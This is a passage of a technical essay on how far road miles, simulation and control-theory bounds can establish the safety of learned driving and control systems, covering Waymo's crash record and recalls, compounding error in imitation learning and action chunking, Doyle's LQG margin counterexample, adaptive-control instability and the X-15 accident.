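A strict engineer would restart the count of miles with each release. Eleven weeks separated the release that introduced the school-bus fault from the one that corrected it. At five million miles a week, a fleet would cover 55 million miles in that time, a fifth of what RAND's calculation requires to bound the death rate. The engineer could instead carry over the old miles, which is reasonable if the new release is no worse than the old one. But the engineer can't establish that from the old miles, and so needs another argument about what the update changed.

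Distribution shift can weaken a test result even more, and it can occur when only the proportions of familiar conditions change. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a failure, which limits its failure rate to one in 100 million miles, and that one mile in a million passes through some unusual condition, such as a closed lane with confusing cones. The fleet has then driven only 300 miles in that condition, which limits its failure rate there to one in 100 miles. If the fleet moves to roads where the condition occupies one mile in a thousand, its overall failure rate could be as high as one in 100,000 miles. This is a thousand times the limit from the test, although neither the car nor its software has changed.

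Waymo's freeway service had a similar problem. By the end of June 2026, the company had updated its software to recognise construction zones better and had begun to resume freeway driving. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo restricted freeway driving elsewhere, and at the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem, without a final fix, and kept them off freeways. It had responded to flooded roads in the same way in April, when, according to its filing with NHTSA, it further restricted driving in conditions where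 a car might meet one.

### What simulation and scenario tests add

Testers can create rare conditions instead of waiting for them. They can lay out the confusing cones on a test track, or simulate them 300,000 times and bound the failure rate in that condition at one in 100,000. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's simulated driving in the tens of billions of miles. Much of the simulation's value comes from closing the loop, so that other cars react when the tested car brakes or swerves, which they don't do in a replay of recorded traffic.

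Scenario tests can also provide some evidence about deaths, which road miles can't yet do. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, a collection of human crashes leaves out any that only a machine would cause.

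When a simulation ends in a crash that engineers can reproduce on a track, they have found a real fault, however crude the simulator. Simulations without a crash are weaker evidence, because they only bound the failure rate of the simulated car in the simulated world. To apply that bound to the road, engineers must also bound how often the simulator misses a real failure. If the target failure rate is one in a billion, checking the simulator against reality can take as much real data as testing the car on the road.

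Even a fix for a known fault can be hard to judge in advance. Waymo deployed its fix for illegal school-bus passing in November 2025, after validation that its recall report describes as successful. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and the NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, is examining others from January 2026. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...* reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

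### Waymo's crash record

Despite these faults, Waymo has the best evidence that a system with learned components can be safe on the road without a published proof. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

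| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

Because there were only three crashes, the upper end of the last interval is 14 times the lower. But human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, so even the upper end is 85% below the human rate.

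The human crash rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them by where its cars drive, using a method from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. For injuries, it also corrects for the estimated 32% of crashes that are not reported to police. It does not correct the rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries in this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

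Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human baseline. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56, so its advantage is 90% in San Francisco but 71% in Phoenix. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, though vehicle age explains little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Some of the remaining differences, such as time of day, are hard to adjust for, but they would have to inflate the human injury rate more than fivefold to account for the whole advantage.

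On surface streets in these five metropolitan areas, Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes with injuries, including serious ones, than the average driver. The data don't show whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo considers its mileage too small to tell and doesn't report deaths separately. At RAND's national rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would not quite be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate was lower. The data also don't cover freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened, or significant snow, which these cities don't get.

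### Whether a record can replace a prior guarantee

A defender of Waymo could reply that human drivers don't come with proofs either, and that delay also leads to injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If a regulator had insisted on a proof that nobody could supply, most of the avoided crashes would presumably have happened. A later RAND study supports this reasoning more generally. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

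This is a good argument for letting Waymo continue, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to let a new system start, because the record didn't exist when Waymo first ran cars without a driver. Strigini makes the same point about airliners. Accident statistics show that most large airliner types have been safe, but a certifier has to decide whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many passengers before anyone corrects the design. Early release also transfers risk from future road users to present ones, and crash rates can't determine whether that is ethical.

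Waymo bases its claim that a release is "safe enough" on a safety case rather than on its driving record. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence, which the company completes before deployment. It describes its crash comparison as a check after deployment, and it also runs a separate layer on board that checks each planned path. A safety case isn't a proof, and much of its evidence can come from tests. But even the company with the strongest record needs an argument in advance, and a proved bound could be part of that argument.

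A bound could also cover faults that don't show up in crash rates. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so the injury figures could have kept improving while it persisted. According to Waymo, the cars had stopped or begun to stop for the bus, and the error was in the decision to move again. A rule that the car must stay still while it detects a bus with flashing lights is simple enough to state and to check against every planned action, whatever the new prediction method produces. The construction zones would have been harder to cover, because in some of those incidents the software failed to recognise the zone, and a proof about how the car behaves in zones it recognises would not have applied.

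## How small model errors grow in a control loop

Developers usually score a learned component one prediction at a time, by comparing its outputs on recorded inputs with the recorded answers and averaging the differences. In a control loop, each output also changes the state of the controlled system, so an error changes the next input. The component then has to predict from a state it would not have reached without the error, and the recordings may not include that state.

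Suppose a steering policy learns from a driver who keeps within a few centimetres of the lane centre. On new recordings of the same driver, each of the policy's actions would put the car 1 cm to the left of where the driver put it. This is a good score, but it doesn't measure how the policy steers when the car is 10 cm off centre, because the driver never strays that far. If the policy halves any offset at each step, the car never gets more than 2 cm off centre. If it ignores the offset, the errors add up to 1 m after 100 steps. If it enlarges the offset by 5% at each step, the car is 26 m off centre after 100 steps. All three policies could score almost equally well on the recordings.

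Researchers call this growth "compounding error." It is a kind of distribution shift that the policy itself causes, so it can happen even on the road where the developers made their recordings.

### Two bounds on the same gap

Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, prove two upper bounds on how far a learning error can push a plant from its target trajectory. The case of a single state variable contains the main idea. The target x* and the actual state x obey

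dx*/dt = g(x*) and dx/dt = g(x) + Δ,

where g describes the closed loop without learning error and Δ is the effect of that error, which never exceeds ε in size. Let r = x − x* be the gap between them. It changes at the rate g(x) − g(x*) + Δ.

Suppose an engineer knows only that g is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that |g(x) − g(x*)| is at most L|r|. In the worst case, all of this difference pushes the state further from its target, so

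d|r|/dt ≤ L|r| + ε.

Multiplying by e^(−Lt) turns this into a limit on how fast |r|e^(−Lt) can rise, namely εe^(−Lt). Integrating from time 0 and multiplying back by e^(Lt) gives

|r(t)| ≤ |r(0)|e^(Lt) + (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

Now suppose that the closed loop is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories converge exponentially. For one variable, this holds at rate α if the slope of g is at most −α everywhere. The difference g(x) − g(x*) then always pulls the state back towards its target, with a strength of at least α|r|. The inequality becomes d|r|/dt ≤ −α|r| + ε, and the same steps give

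|r(t)| ≤ |r(0)|e^(−αt) + (ε/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

The pull towards the target grows with the gap and balances the largest possible error when |r| = ε/α, so a gap that starts at zero can't exceed ε/α. With ε = 0.01, L = 1 per second, α = 1 per second and no initial gap, the two bounds are:

| Time | Exponential bound | Contraction bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.0065 | 0.0039 |
| 1 s | 0.017 | 0.0063 |
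| 5 s | 1.47 | 0.0099 |
| 10 s | 220 | just under 0.01 |

Better training helps much less with the exponential bound. Halving ε halves both bounds, but the exponential one returns to its old value about 0.7 seconds later. To keep the exponential bound below 0.1 for 10 seconds, the developers would have to reduce ε from 0.01 to about 0.0000045.

The exponential bound is an upper limit, and the actual gap may be much smaller. The plant dx/dt = −x has L = 1 and also contracts at rate 1, so both columns of the table apply to it. Its gap after 10 seconds is below 0.01, while the exponential bound allows 220. The bound is so loose here because the Lipschitz constant measures how strongly g responds to a change in the state, but not in which direction. Only a plant such as dx/dt = +x, under a constant error, follows the bound exactly. In a table in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed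 Stability*, Tsukamoto and Chung (2021) list the tracking error of earlier learned planners as increasing exponentially, but they prove only that the bound does. Tsukamoto and colleagues note that a growing bound can still support a safety proof for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead, although it may make them more cautious than necessary.

With several state variables, the contraction bound needs two corrections. Trajectories may converge only when distances in some directions count for more than in others, and converting back to ordinary distance multiplies the bound by a factor κ ≥ 1. The learning error may also grow with the gap, so that its size is at most ε₀ + ε₁|r|. The bound then settles at

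κ(ε₀ + d)/(α − κε₁),

where d is the size of any outside disturbance. With α = 1, κ = 2, ε₀ = 0.01, ε₁ = 0.3 and no disturbance, this gives 0.05. With ε₁ = 0.5 the denominator is zero and there is no bound at all. The slope of the error away from the target therefore matters as well as its size at the target.

Developers can sometimes obtain contraction by changing what the network learns. Tsukamoto and Chung criticise earlier planners in which a network learns to output the planned action. Their own network learns to copy a controller that also steers the system back towards the plan and makes the loop contract, so the contraction bound applies even if their network is no more accurate than the earlier ones.

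Both bounds require a value of ε that holds in every state the plant reaches. Tsukamoto and Chung acknowledge that in practice engineers can only find this value empirically, and they use the network's test error. For policies trained by imitation, the error can be much larger in states the test didn't cover.

### Imitation that fails on a stable plant

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a lower bound showing that errors grow exponentially in some problems. A learner receives n recordings of an expert, each H steps long. It doesn't know the plant's dynamics, and it can't experiment or ask the expert for more recordings. The plant is stable in that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the plant runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert's actions are a smooth, deterministic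 function of the state.

The theorem concerns learners that produce what the authors call simple policies. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state, ignores the past and the time, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state. In the family of problems they construct, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to about εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family gives an error in use of at least

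C · min{1.05ᴴ · εₙ, a cap},

where C doesn't depend on n or H, and the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten actions per second, 1.05ᴴ is about 131. If εₙ falls as 1/√n, the learner would need about 17,000 times as many recordings to make up for this factor. The theorem doesn't depend on how the algorithm uses the recordings, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which optimises a policy on recorded data without trying it on the plant.

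The proof uses two plants that look the same in the recordings but need opposite corrections. For one choice of the authors' parameter, they are

Plant A: p′ = 1.2p + 0.3q + u, q′ = −0.3p + 0.6q + v

Plant B: p′ = −0.95p + 0.3q + u, q′ = 0.6q + v

The state variables are p and q, the actions are u and v, and a prime marks the value one step later. Both plants return to zero when both actions are zero. The expert for plant A chooses u = −1.2p − 0.3q and v = 0.3p, while the expert for plant B chooses u = 0.95p − 0.3q and v = 0. Each expert brings p to zero in one step and reduces q by 40% at every step.

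In the relevant recordings, p starts at 0 and stays there. Both experts choose u = −0.3q and v = 0 in these states, so the recordings are identical and the learner can't tell which plant it has. A smooth policy that matches them must be roughly u = ap − 0.3q near zero, for some number a that the recordings don't determine. This gives p′ = (1.2 + a)p on plant A and p′ = (a − 0.95)p on plant B. So p shrinks on plant A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on plant B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a meets both conditions, and the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes p grow in size by 7.5% at each step on either plant, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

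A policy that did nothing would be safe on both plants. On plant A, a positive p lowers q, and the lower q then pulls p back. The learner cancels this pull by copying the expert's −0.3q term, but it has not learned the −1.2p term that made the pull unnecessary for the expert.

A learner could copy these linear rules perfectly, and p would then stay at zero. The example therefore includes a second region of states, where the expert follows a complicated curve that no finite set of recordings determines exactly. Half of the trajectories start there. After one step, the learner's small error in copying the curve becomes a small nonzero p, which then grows. A learner could avoid this growth by departing from the expert's −0.3q, but it would then make a large imitation error.

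This is consistent with the contraction bound. Each expert's loop contracts, but the learner's error is small only where p = 0. On plant A, the compromise policy's u differs from the expert's by 1.075p, so the error grows with distance from the recorded states, like the ε₁ term, and outweighs the contraction. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner given the dynamics could avoid this problem by searching only among policies that stabilise the plant, though this may take a great deal of computation.

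They also simulated a four-dimensional version of the problem, training policies on 8,192 recordings and running them for up to 32 steps. The expert keeps one coordinate at zero, so they measured a policy's error in use as the largest value that coordinate reached. As an ordinary neural network trained, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error in use rose. A developer who chose the version with the lowest held-out error would therefore have tended to choose a worse one. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first, but their effects faded, and over longer runs they did better than every learned policy. The experiment shows how misleading a test score can be, but the researchers designed the plant to be hard, so it can't show how often real plants behave this way.

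### Policies and recordings that escape the result

The lower bound requires the policy to be simple. Simchowitz and colleagues use a smaller example to show what happens without this restriction. A single state variable obeys x′ = ±1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know the sign. Any rule of the form u = kx makes x grow for at least one sign.

A policy that keeps track of time can apply u = −1.1x on one step and u = +1.1x on the next. One of these exactly cancels the plant's own motion, so x grows at most 2.2-fold before it reaches zero. A policy with memory can do better by using the first step to work out which sign is correct. A policy that can't track time or remember past steps can choose the sign of u based on which of many narrow bands x falls into. This also brings x to zero within a few steps, but the policy is no longer smooth.

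A policy can also choose between the two responses by tossing a coin at every step. Each toss has an even chance of bringing x to zero permanently, and otherwise x grows 2.2-fold. After ten steps, x is still nonzero in only one run out of 1,024, but in that run it has grown more than 2,600-fold. This policy might suit a machine that can tolerate rare failures, but it is a poor way to control a car.

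These strategies are artificial, but robot developers already use policies that are not simple. A diffusion policy, for example, refines random numbers into an action, so the spread of its actions can differ from state to state. In the four-dimensional simulation, diffusion policies did better than the ordinary network and improved further when they executed several actions at a time.

Better recordings can also remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an ordinary smooth policy's error in use grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially, if the recorded states are spread in every direction around the expert's usual path. For plants A and B, recordings with p = 0.1 would show one expert adding −0.12 to the shared −0.3q response and the other adding +0.095.

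### Executing actions in chunks

Executing long chunks can help a policy that responds wrongly to its own errors, because it responds less often, even though it acts on old measurements while each chunk runs. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that this practice is largely confined to imitation learning. The best controllers from reinforcement learning and from model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model at every step, replan as fast as they can.

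Suppose a plant left to itself removes a tenth of any deviation x at each step, so that x′ = 0.9x + u, and a learned policy mistakenly pushes in the direction of the deviation with u = 0.3x. If the policy measures the state at every step, the deviation grows by 20% each time and reaches 4.3 times its original size after eight steps. Suppose instead that the policy plans actions in chunks of eight, measuring the state only at the start of each chunk. Its model wrongly predicts that the deviation will halve at each step, so the planned pushes are 0.3x, 0.15x, 0.075x and so on. The plant's own stability outweighs these shrinking pushes, and the deviation is 25% smaller after eight steps. This only works if the chunk is long enough, since the deviation still grows by 1% per chunk with five actions but shrinks by 8% with six.

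*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the effect of any disturbance on the plant fades exponentially and the chunks exceed a minimum length, the squared error along the whole trajectory is at most a constant multiple of the squared error on the expert's recordings, regardless of the number of steps. The minimum length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the plant and the policy, but it becomes long when disturbances fade slowly. The proof also assumes that the policy would stabilise the plant it implicitly expects when it plans a chunk, even if the real plant is different. In the example, the policy meets this condition because it expects the deviation to halve.

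To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 recordings of a simulated robot arm hanging up a tool. The policies saw the full state, and the expert was a deterministic program, so hidden information and human habits couldn't explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Training a policy to predict long chunks but executing only the first action of each didn't have the same effect. A low-level controller tracked the commanded positions, and they regard it as the source of the arm's stability.

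*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that chunking helps because it relies on older observations, in which fewer of the policy's own errors have accumulated. The paper compares chunking with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Under the paper's smoothness assumptions, the error of a policy that acts on the current state can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps, while with a chunk or delay of k steps it grows at most like (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps with k = 10, this reduces the factor from about a million to 121. The table gives the paper's success rates on simulated tasks, in per cent.

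| Tasks | Current state, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Fitting a square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay works better than chunking. On the tool task, it gives only about half of the improvement, and most of the rest appears when the policy picks a delay at random at each step. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations. They also find that human demonstrators pause, such as before pulling a drawer they have just grasped, and the current state alone doesn't show a policy how long the pause has lasted. Chunking therefore probably works for several reasons, so a high success rate isn't evidence that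 a plant has the stability that Zhang and colleagues' proof requires.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this stability on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. A state counted as stable if the deviation clearly shrank at a rate that would halve it over the measured period, and as unstable if it clearly grew at a rate that would double it. Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of the states in any set were stable, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest met neither criterion.

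The middle group could include states where errors fade slowly. A deviation that shrank by 2% per step would lose only 38% of its size in 24 steps, so it would not count as stable. But the median growth rate was positive in every set of states, equivalent to growth of 15% to 87% over the 24 steps. Most of this growth came early. Over the first eight steps, 40% to 85% of states were unstable, and afterwards the deviation tended to level off. Errors in these tasks therefore don't seem to decay steadily in the way the theorem assumes, though they don't keep growing exponentially either.

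When Goyal let the policies observe the state and replan at every step after the error, the growth often became too slow to count as unstable, but almost none of the previously unstable states became stable. The task-specific policies had learned only from successful demonstrations, which contained few examples of recovery.

### Plants that are unstable on their own

Many machines fall over or drift away without active control, and chunking can be harmful for them. If a plant's deviations grow by 10% per step, one caused by a bump during the first of eight actions nearly doubles before the policy receives its next observation. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that lacks the robot arm's stabilising low-level controller.

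For unstable plants, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much higher lower bound on the error, even when the expert's closed loop is stable. The error in use is at least a constant times min{2ᴴεₙ, 1}, so, apart from the constant, an error of one in a million on the recordings reaches full size in 20 steps. The bound holds even for policies that are random, change abruptly or use the past. The proof needs a plant with many state variables (43 for 100 steps), because with very few a policy can still succeed by trying each possible correction in turn. In the worst case, a developer with an unstable plant can't solve the problem with a better algorithm and needs different recordings.

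Zhang and colleagues obtain such recordings by adding a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before it reaches the plant, while recording the action the expert intended. The disturbances push the plant off its usual path, and the recording captures how the expert brings it back. Errors in a learned policy also enter the plant through the policy's actions, so the disturbances tend to push the plant furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. The developers therefore don't need to explore every direction equally.

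They combine these recordings with ordinary ones, because the noise also shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on disturbed recordings would learn the undisturbed path less accurately. With equal numbers of each, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times

(T/σ²) × (the squared error on the combined recordings),

where T is the number of steps and σ the size of the noise. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. It also favours larger noise, up to a limit set by how sharply the plant and the policies curve.

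On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as two established methods that collect data in several rounds, one of which has the expert correct the learner's own attempts. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. With noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1, policies improved when trained on the intended actions but failed badly when trained on the noisy ones.

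The theorem assumes that the plant responds smoothly, which isn't true of a robot's foot hitting the ground. Its constants also depend on properties of the plant that the learner doesn't know, so the theorem can explain why a method works but not how many centimetres a particular car might stray from its lane. The method also requires someone to disturb the machine while the expert controls it. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and the same is surely true of a car in traffic. Developers could collect the disturbed recordings in a simulator instead, but then the simulator's errors would affect the recoveries that the policy learns.

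## How optimal and adaptive controllers lost their guarantees

Model errors made controllers fail long before deep networks were trained to drive. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists could derive an optimal controller for a given model and prove that certain adaptive controllers would stay stable while adjusting to an unknown plant. The theorems were correct, but some covered only plants that matched the designer's assumptions exactly. A 1% difference between the real plant and its model could make the closed loop unstable.

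### Gain and phase margins

Stability margins measure how far a control loop can change before it becomes unstable. To find them, an engineer imagines cutting the loop and feeding in a sine wave, then calculates the wave's size and timing after it passes through the plant and the controller. A wave that returns with its original size and timing can sustain itself without any input, which puts the loop on the edge of instability.

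The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can rise or fall before some wave returns in this way. Engineers usually give it in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two. The phase margin is the extra lag that would have the same effect, measured as an angle. A phase margin of 60° is a sixth of a cycle, so if the critical wave takes 1.2 seconds per cycle, the loop can tolerate an extra delay of just under 0.2 seconds.

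### An optimal controller with no margin

The linear quadratic regulator is the standard optimal controller for a plant with linear equations. Its designer chooses weights for the squares of the state and the action, and a formula gives the feedback gains that minimise the weighted sum. If the controller measures the whole state, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable when its gain halves or rises by any amount, or when its phase lag grows by up to 60°.

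Few machines can measure their whole state, so designers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. The filter is also optimal if its model of the plant and the noise is correct. But *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that an optimal controller combined with a Kalman filter has no guaranteed stability margins.

The proof is a plant with two state variables:

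dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller receives only y, and w and v are random noise with strengths σ and 1. The cost per unit of time is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q makes the controller more aggressive. The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

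Suppose the actuator pushes m times as hard as the model predicts, while the filter still assumes that m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

The first condition fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so the limit is 1.01. With time in seconds, an actuator 2% stronger than the model predicts makes deviations double about every 16 seconds. The table, calculated from Doyle's equations, gives the changes in actuator strength that the loop can tolerate.

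| q and σ | f and d | Fall allowed, full state measured | Fall allowed, with filter | Rise allowed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 8.5% | 4% |
| 60 | 10 | 80% | 7% | 1% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 98% | 1% | 0.01% |

With the full state measured, the loop tolerates any increase in gain and becomes more robust as f grows, but with the filter it becomes more fragile. When f and d are both 10, a constant signal returns after going around the loop with the same sign and 100/101 of its original size, so a 1% increase in gain is enough to sustain it.

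Doyle points out that lower control weights and larger assumed noise make the design more sensitive here, although engineers had often thought they made designs less sensitive. Plants that are stable on their own can have equally small margins. Designers who use the filter therefore have to check the margins of each design, as designers did with older methods. Doyle also suggests designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which deliberately makes it less than optimal.

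### Adaptive controllers and fast dynamics

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, which is meant to compensate for an inaccurate model. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive algorithms were stable from any starting point. These proofs all assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which for a simple plant is the number of integrations between the action and the output. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined this assumption. Real plants always contain extra fast dynamics, such as an actuator's response, so nobody knows their relative degree exactly.

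In their example, the designer believes that the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants its output to follow a reference model, dy*/dt = −3y* + 3r, where r is the command. The controller is u = ay + br. If the designer is right about the plant, a = −1 and b = 1.5 give a perfect match. The controller has to find these gains by itself, using the error e = y* − y:

da/dt = ye and db/dt = re.

In the real plant, the action first passes through extra dynamics that settle about fifteen times faster than the rest of the plant. They have little effect on slow signals. A sine wave at 1 radian per second loses 0.4% of its amplitude and lags by an extra 7.5°. At 16.1 radians per second, however, the wave loses about half its amplitude and lags by an extra 94°, which brings the plant's total lag to 180°. According to the designer's model, any fixed a below 0.5 gives a stable loop, but on the real plant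 the loop is unstable if a is below about −17.

The adaptation can push a past this limit. Suppose the command r is zero and a constant disturbance offsets the measured output. The reference output y* is then zero, so e = −y and

da/dt = −y².

This rate is never positive, so *a* can only fall. Stronger feedback makes the measured output smaller but can't make it exactly zero, so *a* keeps falling until the loop becomes unstable. In Rohrs and colleagues' simulation, the output settled for a long time before this happened, so an engineer watching only the output would have thought the controller was working. The drift occurs however small the disturbance is, but a disturbance one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to cause instability.

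Instability can also arise without this slow drift. When the command contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the adaptation increasingly amplified that frequency. The plant's 180° lag made the returning wave reinforce itself, and the loop became unstable while the gains were still in the range a linear analysis had shown to be safe. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second caused no instability in the simulation.

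Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. They proved that part of the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, meaning that the ratio of its output to its input has no upper limit. But they describe their argument from there to instability as somewhat heuristic and support it with simulations. *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982) used disturbances of a few millionths to demonstrate the instability. After two other researchers found mistakes in these simulations, the 1983 paper used disturbances between 0.1 and 3.

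Later researchers questioned how general the example was and repaired the algorithms. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, notes that the instability under a sine-wave command depends on the controller's initial gains and the frequency of the command, and that changing either can restore stability. Nguyen also lists several modifications that stabilise the same plant, including one that adds a term to the adaptation rule:

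da/dt = ye − νy²a.

With a zero command, this becomes −y²(1 + νa), so the drift stops at a = −1/ν. For ν = 0.426, which Nguyen chose to give a phase margin of 45°, it stops at about −2.3, far from the limit of −17. In exchange, the plant no longer follows the reference model exactly.

These repairs counter the claim that adaptive control is unusable, but the designer must still know something about the neglected dynamics. Nguyen calculates that ν must be at least 0.117 for this plant, using the equations of the fast dynamics that the original designer left out. Nguyen acknowledges that such modifications don't entirely eliminate the problem when the nature of the uncertainty isn't fully known.

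### The loss of the X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew both in dense air, where a small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply, and above 100 km, where they had almost no effect. The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It didn't need accurate aerodynamic data, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere.

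The MH-96 had no proof of stability, and by the usual 3/n rule, its record of 64 flights could rule out only a loss rate above about 5% per flight. Its designers also knew that slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the small oscillation, so the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum during re-entry, when the air was already dense enough to make that gain too high. A large command could then drive the tail surfaces at their top speed and saturate the electronics, which hid the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one could remove control of the other. The pilot briefly lost roll control this way on two flights.

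On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading, and almost four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° per second, and 17 seconds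 after that, the aircraft started to break up.

The accident is usually described as a failure of adaptive control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce it by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96. They had no recorded data from the flight, so they relied on an account based largely on radio messages. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the MH-96 began to oscillate. However, the simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre early in the flight or the recovery from the spin.

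Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof and accounts for the limits on how far the tail surfaces can move. It survived the same simulated failure with little loss of performance. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. This claim goes far beyond the evidence, because they tested the new controller against only one assumed failure, of a kind it was designed to handle. Their journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), says only that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

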